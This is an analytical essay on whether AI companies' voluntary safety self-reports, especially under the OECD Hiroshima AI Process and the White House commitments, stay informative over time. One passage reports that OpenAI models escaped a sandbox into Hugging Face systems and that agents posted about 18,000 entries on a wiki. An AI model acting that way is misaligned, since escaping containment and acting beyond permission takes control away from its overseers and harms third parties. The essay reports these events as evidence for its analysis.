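# Do Companies' Regular Self-Reports under Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Stay Informative?

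## When self-reports without penalties carry information

A periodic self-report is an organisation's account of its own practices, which it publishes or submits at regular intervals. Listed companies file them with securities regulators, governments send them to United Nations bodies, and large firms publish them about labour conditions in their supply chains. AI developers now produce them too. Through the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 governments ask developers to answer a common list of questions about how they manage risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. Outside researchers send the companies questionnaires every year, and some companies have committed in their safety policies to report or review at fixed intervals.

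The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It also found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Most AI self-reporting therefore takes place under non-binding frameworks, which are sets of commitments or questions with no legal penalty for ignoring them or answering badly. A company that answers badly may still lose customers, staff or goodwill among legislators. Some voluntary schemes have a legal backstop, meaning a law that authorities can apply if voluntary reporting fails, or one that gives a voluntary report legal effect.

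A self-report is informative if it would change a careful reader's view of the organisation. Three tests decide whether it would:

1. Does the report answer the question?
2. Does it add something since the last report?
3. Does it match outside evidence?

A question counts as unanswered if the company leaves it blank, marks it not applicable without giving a reason, or responds with text that does not address it. Evasive text is the hardest of these to count because it looks like an answer. A company also sets itself a question when it makes a review promise, which is a stated commitment to revise, assess or report again by a date or at an interval. If the date passes and no review appears, readers are in much the same position as if the company had left a question blank.

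The test of novelty matters because companies report repeatedly. Boilerplate is text with nothing specific in it that is repeated from report to report or shared between reporters. Some of it was a good answer when it was first written. A reader who saw the same paragraph a year ago learns little from it now, unless there was reason to doubt that the practice would continue.

A company can answer every question with fresh text each year and still describe things it does not do. Researchers who study organisations call a lasting gap between an organisation's displayed policies and its actions "decoupling". Only evidence from outside the report, such as an incident, a leaked document or a test that outsiders can run, can reveal that gap.

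### The unravelling argument

If readers treat silence as bad news, all but the worst organisations disclose even unflattering information without being legally required to. Economists call this unravelling. The standard references are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*.

Milgrom models a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and wants to sell as much of it as he can. He may report or conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check his claims in a demonstration or because truth-in-advertising laws forbid lying. If reporting takes no money or effort and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that whatever the salesman withholds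 is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Suppose the quality of many companies' safety practices is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can either prove it or stay silent. Readers see the proven scores and must guess the rest. Every company wants readers to rate it as highly as possible.

Suppose readers first assume that a silent company has the average score, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by disclosing, because its true score is higher than readers assume. The companies that remain silent all score between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Readers who notice this lower their guess to 25, so every company between 25 and 50 also prefers to disclose. The silent companies now average 12.5, and the guess falls again. The process stops only when readers take silence to mean the worst possible score, 0, and only a company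 with that score has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Now let disclosure cost something, say 10 points on the same scale. A company speaks only if its score minus 10 beats the guess about silent companies. The same sequence runs more slowly and stops sooner:

| Step | Free disclosure: readers' guess about a silent company | Companies still silent | Disclosure costs 10: readers' guess | Companies still silent |
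|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | below 50 | 50 | below 60 |
| 2 | 25 | below 25 | 30 | below 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | below 12.5 | 20 | below 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | below 6.25 | 15 | below 25 |
| End | 0 | none above 0 | 10 | below 20 |

To find the end point, let t be the score at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Silent companies score between 0 and t, so readers guess that they average t/2. The company at t is indifferent when t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. Companies that score below 20 stay silent and all others disclose, and readers correctly guess that the silent companies average 10.

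Clever readers and companies could reason through these steps before the first report appears. Less clever readers might stop at the first row. If they always assume that a silent company is average, their guess stays at 50, and with a cost of 10 every company below 60 stays silent. The share of silent companies triples, from 20% to 60%. The companies and the cost of disclosure are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from how readers interpret silence.

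Two conditions in Milgrom's argument matter for the design of a reporting scheme. First, the buyer can see that something is missing. Readers of a company's report can see this too if the report follows a fixed list of questions or the company has promised a review by a certain date, but not if the company picks its own topics in a free-form report. Second, the salesman cannot lie. Milgrom's result concerns voluntary disclosure, but it depends on a demonstration or a law that keeps the disclosed part honest. Without that check, much less of the argument holds.

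### Conditions under which unravelling fails

The cost of reporting is the mildest obstacle. In the example, companies that score below twice the cost stay silent, so the bottom tenth stay silent at a cost of 5 and all of them do at a cost of 50. For an AI company, the cost might be staff time, or what rivals gain from reading about its methods or attackers from reading about its safeguards. As long as readers know roughly how large the cost is, they can still draw a fair conclusion from silence. This is harder when a company can claim confidentiality and nobody can judge whether the claim is justified.

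A second reason a company may stay silent is that it does not have the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyzes the case where readers cannot tell a company that is hiding a result from one that never obtained it. Suppose disclosure is again free, but each company has an even chance of knowing its own score. Companies that do not know their scores must stay silent, and their scores average 50. Companies with bad scores can hide among them. Readers then guess about 41 for a silent company, and every informed company below 41 stays silent. The silent group averages 41 because it combines the uninformed half of companies, averaging 50, with a further 21% of all companies, averaging about 21. If nine companies in ten know their scores, the cutoff falls to 24.

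This matters for AI because a company that leaves blank a question about, say, how often its safeguards fail may never have measured the rate. Readers cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad figure or has none, which is arguably worse. Regular reporting should help, because a company that gave a figure last year can hardly claim this year that it cannot produce one. An answer that disappears therefore deserves more suspicion than one that was never given. In the example, last year's answer moves the reader from the even-chance case towards the nine-in-ten case. This only helps if somebody compares the two years' reports.

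Unverifiable claims reduce what readers learn more than either cost or ignorance does. If companies can claim any score without being checked, and each simply wants the highest estimate it can get, then every company claims 100 and readers learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the case where the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a company wants readers to place it exactly 10 points above its true score and dislikes being placed too high as much as too low. It can then credibly convey only whether its score is below or above 30. Readers guess 15 if it reports "below" and 65 if it reports "above". A company at exactly 30 wants a guess of 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report. With any finer scale, companies would be tempted to exaggerate until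 the scale lost its meaning. Once companies want to be placed 25 or more points above their true scores, they can't credibly convey anything about those scores.

When outsiders cannot check a self-report, a vague statement may be the most that readers have reason to believe, so vagueness is not necessarily a sign of laziness. A more precise statement deserves no extra credit for its precision if no one can check it. The test of outside evidence is therefore required alongside the other two.

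Everything above, apart from the case of readers who always guess 50, assumes that readers reason correctly about silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Participants in both roles also stated their beliefs, so the researchers could distinguish those who misjudged the other side from those who judged correctly but acted oddly.

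Unravelling was incomplete, as senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, in both their stated beliefs and their actions. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Confusion among senders does not explain the withholding, because they expected leniency and were right on average.

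A minority of lenient readers is enough to keep more companies silent. In the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 10, the borderline score rises from 20 to 36 if a quarter of readers assume a silent company is average, the rest reason correctly, and companies care about their average standing among all readers. If half the readers are lenient, it rises to about 47. Even with no disclosure cost, the bottom third of companies lose nothing by staying silent when half the readers are lenient.

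Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Yearly reports alone do not provide that feedback, because readers can correct a guess about omitted information only if they later learn what it was, and a second omission does not reveal that. Follow-up might, if a reviewer returns in the next round to an earlier unanswered question or unmet promise. Without follow-up, a scheme could publish annual reports for a decade and leave its readers as trusting as they were at the start. This extrapolates from a simple laboratory game, and professional analysts or officials may well be harder to fool than the participants were. Still, it gives a reason to check whether real schemes include such follow-up.

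### Measuring repetition

Whether a report adds anything since the last one is partly a matter of judgement, but researchers in accounting have found a way to measure the mechanical part. They compare this year's text with last year's and compute how similar the two are. The usual measure is cosine similarity. List every word that occurs in either document and count how often each document uses it. That gives two rows of numbers, A and B. Then:

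cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The numerator multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two rows. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The fraction is 1 when the two documents use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no words in common.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) illustrates the cosine similarity formula with three short sentences. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" contain six different words between them. The word counts are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the first sentence and six 1s for the second, so the numerator is 5, the denominator is √5 × √6, and the similarity is 0.91. The first sentence and "We expect weakness in sales" have five words each and share two, so their similarity is 2/5, or 0.40.

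The measure ignores meaning, so it can miss important changes and exaggerate unimportant ones. "We will pause training if safeguards fail" and "We may pause training if safeguards fail" have a similarity of 0.86, although the second sentence commits the company to nothing. In a document of several thousand words, that edit would barely move the score from 1. Conversely, "Sales should grow" and "We expect demand to increase" share no words and score 0, though a reader would learn much the same from either. A high score therefore shows that a document mostly repeats an earlier one, but the document may still contain important changes. Somebody has to read the edits to find the material changes, which are those that alter what a commitment requires, such as its scope, threshold, strength or consequence.

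Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, brought the cosine measure into accounting research. They applied it to Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), the section in which managers explain the year in the annual report that every listed American company must file (the 10-K). Their premise was that this section is potentially uninformative if it barely changes after the business has changed a great deal. A report that barely changes after a quiet year may be entirely honest, so a similarity score means little without some independent sign of how much there was to report.

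By that standard the filings did reasonably well. Companies that had gone through larger economic changes modified the section more, and share prices reacted more strongly to filings with larger modifications, although analysts' earnings forecasts did not respond to them. But over roughly a decade the sections grew longer, the modifications shrank, and the price reaction to modifications weakened. Brown and Tucker took this as a sign that the section was becoming less useful.

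Cohen and colleagues disputed the conclusion. They compared American companies' quarterly and annual filings from 1995 to 2014 with each company's filing for the same period a year before. Every month they sorted companies into five groups by how similar the two filings were, and calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the shares of companies that had changed their text least and betting against those that had changed it most. Prices hardly reacted to the changes on the day of filing, which agrees with the weakening that Brown and Tucker had seen. In the months that followed, however, the investor would have gained 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month beyond what standard risk factors explain, or up to 7% a year. The gain exceeded 22% a year for changes in the section on risk factors alone, a figure that Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) kept in the version published by the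 *Journal of Finance*. Changed text also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits.

One of their cases shows how small the signal can be. Baxter International, a maker of medical products, had published very similar annual reports for years. Its February 2010 report changed a warning about possible "additional charges" for its Colleague infusion pump to "substantial additional charges", added a mention of asset impairments, and named the pump almost three times as often as the year before. The share price did not react for two months. Then the *New York Times* reported that the American drug regulator was tightening its rules for such pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling the Colleague from the American market. The shares lost more than a fifth of their value in the two weeks around those articles.

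The two papers disagree about what a weak market reaction shows. Brown and Tucker inferred from it that the text was less informative. Cohen and colleagues' evidence indicates that the text contained plenty of information, but investors were not comparing it with the previous year's. Using download records from the regulator's website, they found that the later price drift was smaller where more investors had downloaded this year's report together with last year's. Investors also responded better to changes that the company itself flagged, in phrases such as "compared to last year". A muted response from readers therefore seems to be poor evidence that a report is empty, and informativeness has to mean what a careful reader could learn, whatever actual readers did. This does not affect Brown and Tucker's other finding, that the management section was growing longer and changing less.

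It also suggests that a company's own account of its revisions is worth checking. If readers rely on the company to point out what is new, a change it omits may go unnoticed for a long time. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes to a safety framework that the company leaves out of its own account of the revision. A company that makes ten material changes and lists six of them has a silent revision rate of 40%.

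Comparing American securities filings with AI reports requires care because the filings are mandatory and carry penalties. According to a Harvard Magazine (2019) article on the *Lazy Prices* research, investors can sue a company that omits a foreseeable problem, which gives it a strong incentive to include even minor details. Many companies still print nearly identical reports year after year, so the threat of a lawsuit evidently does not guarantee new text.

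The threat of lawsuits may make changes in a company's report informative. Cohen and colleagues classified 86% of the changes in their sample as negative in tone, and they suggest that lawsuits are part of the reason, since class actions mostly concern bad news that a company failed to mention. A company that expects trouble edits its report because it fears being sued, and one that leaves its text alone probably has little bad news to disclose. Under a non-binding framework, that fear is absent. An AI company that expects trouble can leave last year's paragraph as it stands, and the edits it does make may lean towards good news. In American filings, unchanged text was on average a good sign, but readers can't assume the same of a report where omissions carry no penalty, even though its similarity score is just as easy to compute.

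## Company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process in 2025 and 2026

Company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process are the closest AI equivalent to the annual filings of listed companies. Every company gets the same questions, and all the answers appear on one public website. But participation is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers.

### How the scheme works

The G7 governments started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By December they had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks before release, labelling AI-generated content, supporting technical standards and protecting personal data. In 2024 the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways of "monitoring the voluntary adoption"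 of the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

The first questionnaire, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts. Eight questions cover identifying risks, eight cover managing risks and security, and eight cover governance and incidents. Five are about transparency, four about safety research, four about benefits to society, and two about how users can recognise AI systems and their output. Many items combine several questions. For example, one asks whether the company uses risk metrics and with what caveats, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and whether the company rewards people who do. Counting these separately gives about 60 questions. If a company answers only part of an item, no blank space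 shows readers that it skipped the rest.

Almost all the answers are free text of any length. The questions are about practices and hardly ever about events. Eight of them mention incidents, but none asks a company to list the incidents it has had.

The OECD invites companies to update their reports every year. Before submitting, a company ticks a box to confirm that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the report in full, with a notice that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies send. In Milgrom's argument, buyers could learn from a salesman's silence only because a law or a demonstration kept him from lying when he did speak. The Hiroshima scheme has no such check of its own, so outsiders have to check the reports.

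### What companies filed in 2025

In 2025, 25 organisations filed reports. By the launch, 13 companies had pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD's launch announcement (2025). All 13 filed reports. The other 12 organisations included the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and a preparatory school in South Korea.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give the most critical reading of these reports in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They read 24 of the 25 reports (the last arrived in late December), received 110 survey responses (researchers were the largest group), and interviewed people who had designed the scheme or might use it. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, with a median between 17 and 18, calculated from the page counts in the study's appendix.

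A report's length was a poor guide to its content. TELUS Digital, an IT services company, filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Those questions do not count as unanswered, since the company gave a reason. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, compared with 14 for the Korean school's.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is short because it mostly refers readers to other documents. Of its 39 answers, 33 do little more than name a section of the company's online Transparency Hub or another of its documents. One answer is just "yes", which is all the form allowed for that question. The other five contain some information of their own, and the fullest of these describe how the company trains its staff and how it tells users that they are talking to an AI system.

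Answering with a link can be reasonable. The linked page may be more detailed than another company's written answer, and a company that already publishes a lot has some reason not to repeat it. But the page can change after the report is filed. By July 2026, the page that most of these links lead to, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, described a framework that the company uses to comply with SB 53, a California AI safety law that did not exist when Anthropic filed its report in April 2025. A reader who follows the 2025 links today therefore finds later answers. If the 2026 report uses the same links, readers will need an old copy of the page to see what changed between the two years.

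Anthropic was an extreme case, but about a third of the reporting organizations relied heavily on links. Bogen and colleagues found that some linked to documents instead of answering, while others used links only to add detail to their answers. They advised companies to answer within the report, even if that means pasting in previously published text. They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the most resources for reporting, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on documents they had already chosen to publish. Smaller developers tended to describe their testing well but say little about their governance, and some included promotional material.

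OpenAI wrote out most of its answers. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before OpenAI develops it any further. It also says that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, red-teamed GPT-4o, meaning they attacked the model to find its weaknesses. Both statements are specific enough for an outsider to hold OpenAI to them. However, the red-teaming figures came from a document OpenAI had already published about GPT-4o, which it had launched almost a year earlier.

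Bogen and colleagues found that companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but seldom gave error rates or benchmark results that would show how well these worked. Most also did not distinguish measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. This distinction is especially important when companies report every year. Suppose a company writes that it "assesses models for misuse before release" when it has only begun to set up such assessments. If it has finished setting them up a year later, it can repeat the sentence, which is now true, and readers will not be able to tell from the text that anything changed.

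The questions were partly at fault, because many could be answered with little more than a yes. The form also let each company decide what its report covered. Thirteen reporters described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as AI users. Two companies could therefore answer the same question fully without giving readers anything to compare.

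The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covered the first 20 reports, although the OECD now gives the figure as 25, the total for the whole year. Its tone is friendlier, and the summary published as *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes layered safeguards, growing investment in safety research and a "cultural shift" towards transparency. It also contains some useful findings. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most reporting organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks.

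The two analyses conflict less than their tone suggests. The OECD collected the practices that companies described, while Bogen and colleagues asked whether a reader could compare or verify those descriptions. The first reports did contain something new for readers who had never seen a company's safety practices set out in one place, and Bogen and colleagues themselves call the responses informative. But the reports were weaker on the first test than their length suggests, and they gave outsiders little to check.

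### Why companies report, and why they object to scores

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, researchers at the University of Tokyo describe interviews with 11 of the first 19 organizations to report, most of them Japanese and four American. Some wanted to show international bodies that they followed global norms or to win the trust of regulators. Others were writing for business customers, the general public or their own staff. Many thought preparing the report was as valuable as the report itself, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and settle who was responsible for what. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also lists internal benefits that reporting organizations described, and Bogen and colleagues heard that the process helps companies find gaps in their governance.

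All of this testimony comes from companies that chose to take part and have an interest in describing the exercise as worthwhile. Their account is still plausible, since any large organisation learns something when it has to write down how it works. But a company sorts out its responsibilities mainly while preparing its first report. If that is the main benefit, the company gains less from the second report and has less reason to put effort into new text.

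When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in June 2025, several participants objected strongly. They feared that simple rankings would distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part. According to the OECD summary, ranking might also penalise honesty. That worry is reasonable if a company that admits a weakness would score below one that omits it. A scoring system could avoid this by giving omissions the lowest marks.

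Leaving the reports unscored also has drawbacks, since it protects evasive companies as well as honest ones. Unravelling depends on good companies gaining from disclosure, but Bogen and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly tell from these reports which companies have stronger practices, so those companies gain little reputation by reporting. They add that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose their own gaps.

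### How many filed again

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 35 reports for 2026, 16 of them from organisations that had also reported in 2025. The counts below include Google.

| Group | Organisations | Filed in 2026, by 30 November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2025 reporters | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| First filed February to May 2025 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| First filed October to December 2025 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
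| Pledged by the February 2025 launch | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Pledged in May 2026 | 56 | 21 | 38% |
| Pledged in May 2026, had reported in 2025 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Pledged in May 2026, had never reported | 40 | 10 | 25% |

About two-thirds of the companies filed again, which is respectable for a scheme without penalties. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Infosys and Hitachi, whose first reports were less than a year old.

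Nine organisations had not filed a second report by the end of November 2026. Three of them, Amazon, ABEJA and Milestone, had first reported in October or November 2025, so they were between 12 days and about six weeks late, if "annually" means within 12 months. TELUS Digital did not file, but its parent company did. The other five, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, KYP.ai, ai21 and West Lake, had gone well over a year without an update. The 2026 reports also included 19 from newcomers, such as the Canadian model developer Cohere, the advertising company Criteo and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Meta and xAI have neither reported nor pledged to.

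When the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD's launch announcement (2026). Six months later, just over a third had done so. Amazon, SoftBank, Mistral AI and Capgemini were among those that had not. Fourteen of the 35 organisations that had reported, including Anthropic and NTT, were not on the pledge list. The figures suggest that a past report is a better predictor of a new one than a pledge is, although many of the first-time pledgers are small firms with fewer staff to write a report.

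The pledge had no deadline, so companies that have not yet reported have not broken it. The OECD had encouraged companies to file by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. In November, OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gave 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for a forthcoming analytical report. With the later date, a company that ignored the September one has lost nothing. The extension may well produce a fuller analysis, and a final count of the pledges should wait until the January date has passed.

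The public list includes only reports that were received, so missing reports are hard to notice. To find out whether SoftBank has stopped reporting, a reader must search for its name in both years and work out when an update was due.

### What version 2.0 changed

The second round used a form that the OECD had revised after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Some of the companies that answer the questions helped to shape them. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, wrote in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that the company contributed to the new version.

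In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a company first states whether it is a model developer, an application developer that builds products on models, a deployer that uses AI in its work, or some combination of these. Symbols beside each question show which roles it is meant for. Many questions combine tick-boxes with space for free text. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser without a person directing each step.

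In 2025, for example, the OECD asked when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all, and how". It now offers 15 measures to tick, including isolation from outside networks, limits on internet access, audit logs and human control over riskier tests. A company that uses the list can no longer answer with just a general sentence about high standards.

Tick-boxes also let readers count how many organisations report a given practice. The first 31 reports under the new form were submitted between June and September 2026, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they address agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight, including a firm with fewer than ten employees,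 describe assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach.

Those figures are more useful than most of what came out of the first round. They show that six organisations work with agents but report no specific way of identifying the risks. Finding that out from free text would have required reading every report closely. But the figures still only count what companies claim, and ticking a box takes less effort than writing a paragraph and gives a sceptical reader less to question.

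Some of the form's instructions also make it unclear what a blank or "Not applicable" means. Companies may complete the list of test-security measures "at the level of detail they consider appropriate", so an unticked box for network isolation could mean that the company does not isolate its tests or that it chose not to go into detail. Companies that have no public channel for reporting incidents, or no programme that rewards people for disclosing risks, are instructed to write "Not applicable". Answering "none" would be more informative, because "Not applicable" is also the answer a company would give if the question made no sense for it. The question about exchanging incident reports with third parties is better designed, since "No" and "Not applicable" are separate options.

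### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The new form makes it harder to tell whether companies have added anything since last year. For three subjects, the table shows the old questions, two companies' first answers to them, and the new questions.

| Subject | Question in 2025 | OpenAI's answer in 2025 | Anthropic's answer in 2025 | Question in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying risks | How the company defines and classifies risks | "High" and "Critical" capability levels, plus a company-wide risk framework | Refers to its Transparency Hub | Four tick-boxes, then free text on thresholds for severe risks |
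| Secure testing | When and how tests take place in secure environments | Used for unreleased models, sensitive data and some red-teaming, with restricted access, logging and monitoring | Refers to its Transparency Hub | Fifteen tick-boxes, then who is responsible |
| Reports from outsiders | Whether third parties can report incidents or vulnerabilities | A disclosure policy, a feedback form and a bug bounty | Refers to its Transparency Hub | Whether the company receives reports, shares them, both or neither, then with whom and how |

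OpenAI's 2025 answer on secure testing did not mention network isolation. If the company ticks the box for network isolation in 2026, the practice may be new, or it may be an old one that the company had no reason to mention before. A similarity score would not show which, because the wording of the two reports would differ even if nothing at the company had changed. Anthropic's reports offer hardly any first-year text to compare.

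OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each submitted a second report, but it is still unclear how much these add to their first ones. Comparing reports will be easier in 2027 if the OECD leaves the questionnaire unchanged, but participants in the first round suggested updating it every year to keep up with the technology. A fixed core of questions with a changing supplement would partly meet both aims. Bogen and colleagues proposed a more direct solution: encouraging companies to explain how their governance has changed over time and which of their measures are only planned. Version 2.0 partly does this by asking companies how often they review their risk practices and what events trigger a review.

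Events in the summer of 2026 are an unusually good chance to apply the third test, which checks whether reports match outside evidence. OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running AI systems safely, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. In September, OpenAI confirmed its role in the wiki incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). The company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems behave unexpectedly.

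Yet the OECD had been asking companies since February 2025 how they share information about incidents and whether they do so publicly. A company can apparently answer those questions without having decided which incidents it will disclose. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki episode as another instance of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Established procedures covered security incidents but not misalignment. Questions about general practice do not reveal that kind of gap, but asking companies to list the past year's incidents might.

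OpenAI's second report is dated to the third quarter of 2026, so readers would naturally look for the sandbox escape in its answers on test security and incidents. The form does not require the company to mention it there, so a report could be accurate in every answer and still leave readers with the wrong impression. A company can truthfully tick "isolated and secure test environments" after a model has broken out of one, because the box records only that the company uses the measure, not whether it worked. The question on learning from incident reports begins with the words "Following deployment", so it does not cover incidents that happen while a company is still testing a model.

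Anthropic's second report is dated to the second quarter, before the summer's disclosures, but the OECD published it in October. Its information was therefore at least three months old when it came out. AI companies' models and incidents change from month to month, so a yearly report can be out of date on the subjects readers care about most, through no fault of the company.

### Risks, mitigations and the threshold for taking part

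Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unmitigated?* that version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire improves on the first but still has no questions about which AI risks a company faces or which risks each of its mitigations addresses. A company could therefore describe its risk management at length without naming any risks.

The study covers a wider group of companies than the Hiroshima reporters. Its sample consists of the 100 largest listed companies in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from each company, and used a language model and human reviewers to record which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. About a third of the 100 largest acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

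An exploratory part of the study covered mitigations. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one, but they rarely connected it to a specific risk. If a company lists red-teaming, content filters and a bug bounty without saying which risks they address, a reader can't tell whether any of them would stop someone from using the model to help design a biological weapon, even if all three work well. The reader also can't spot a risk that has no mitigation, which is probably the most important thing such a report could reveal.

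The study is limited evidence about the Hiroshima scheme because it covers only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and because the researchers gathered most of the documents before version 2.0 appeared. The new form also addresses the matter somewhat more than the criticism implies. It gives companies the option to describe situations in which their systems could pose intolerable risk, and how their mitigations increase with a model's capabilities. But a general description of this kind would not show which risks remain uncovered. Saeri and colleagues note that stricter models already exist. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a statement that lists every control and justifies including it or leaving it out.

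The OECD asks for less than this because it wants more organisations to report. It designed version 2.0 to be simpler, especially for small and medium-sized firms. Participants in the first round had said that structured answers and separate tracks for different roles would make it easier to take part and to compare reports. Bogen and colleagues, who want more detail, concede that asking for too much could discourage companies, particularly small ones. This risk matters because the scheme has no penalties, so a company that finds the questions too intrusive can leave.

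Participation grew from 25 reports in 2025 to 35 in the first 11 months of 2026. Most of the growth came from organisations that use AI or build products with it. Their reports may be useful to their customers, but they add little to what outsiders know about the most capable models. Most of the few companies that build those models were already reporting, and these companies have the staff to answer harder questions.

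The threshold can therefore be low for a small French software firm and higher for OpenAI or Google. The form already sorts companies by role, so the OECD could ask only model developers to match each major risk with its mitigations. Saeri and colleagues propose something similar for large companies, with a common core of risks for all of them and further risks that depend on sector and role. A leading developer might refuse and drop out, and few readers would notice because the present list has no row for a missing report.

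## Deadlines and reviews promised under the White House and Seoul commitments

The OECD gave AI companies a form to fill in, but no government gave them a list of questions to answer after they made promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. To check whether a company had kept a promise, readers had to search its own publications, and they could call the company late only if the promise had a deadline.

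### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House's eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

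In its fact sheet, archived in AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration said it was also working on an executive order and legislation. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, but the commitments included no reporting deadlines. The White House promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities but set up no way to monitor them.

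Outsiders checked whether companies had kept the White House commitments. On the first anniversary, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later published the fullest assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

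The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. They accepted only evidence that the companies had released, and ignored leaks and press reports.

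The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places.

Model-weight security had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that does not fit these scores.)

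A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, not that the company did nothing. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have protected its model weights well, published nothing about it and scored zero without breaking its promise.

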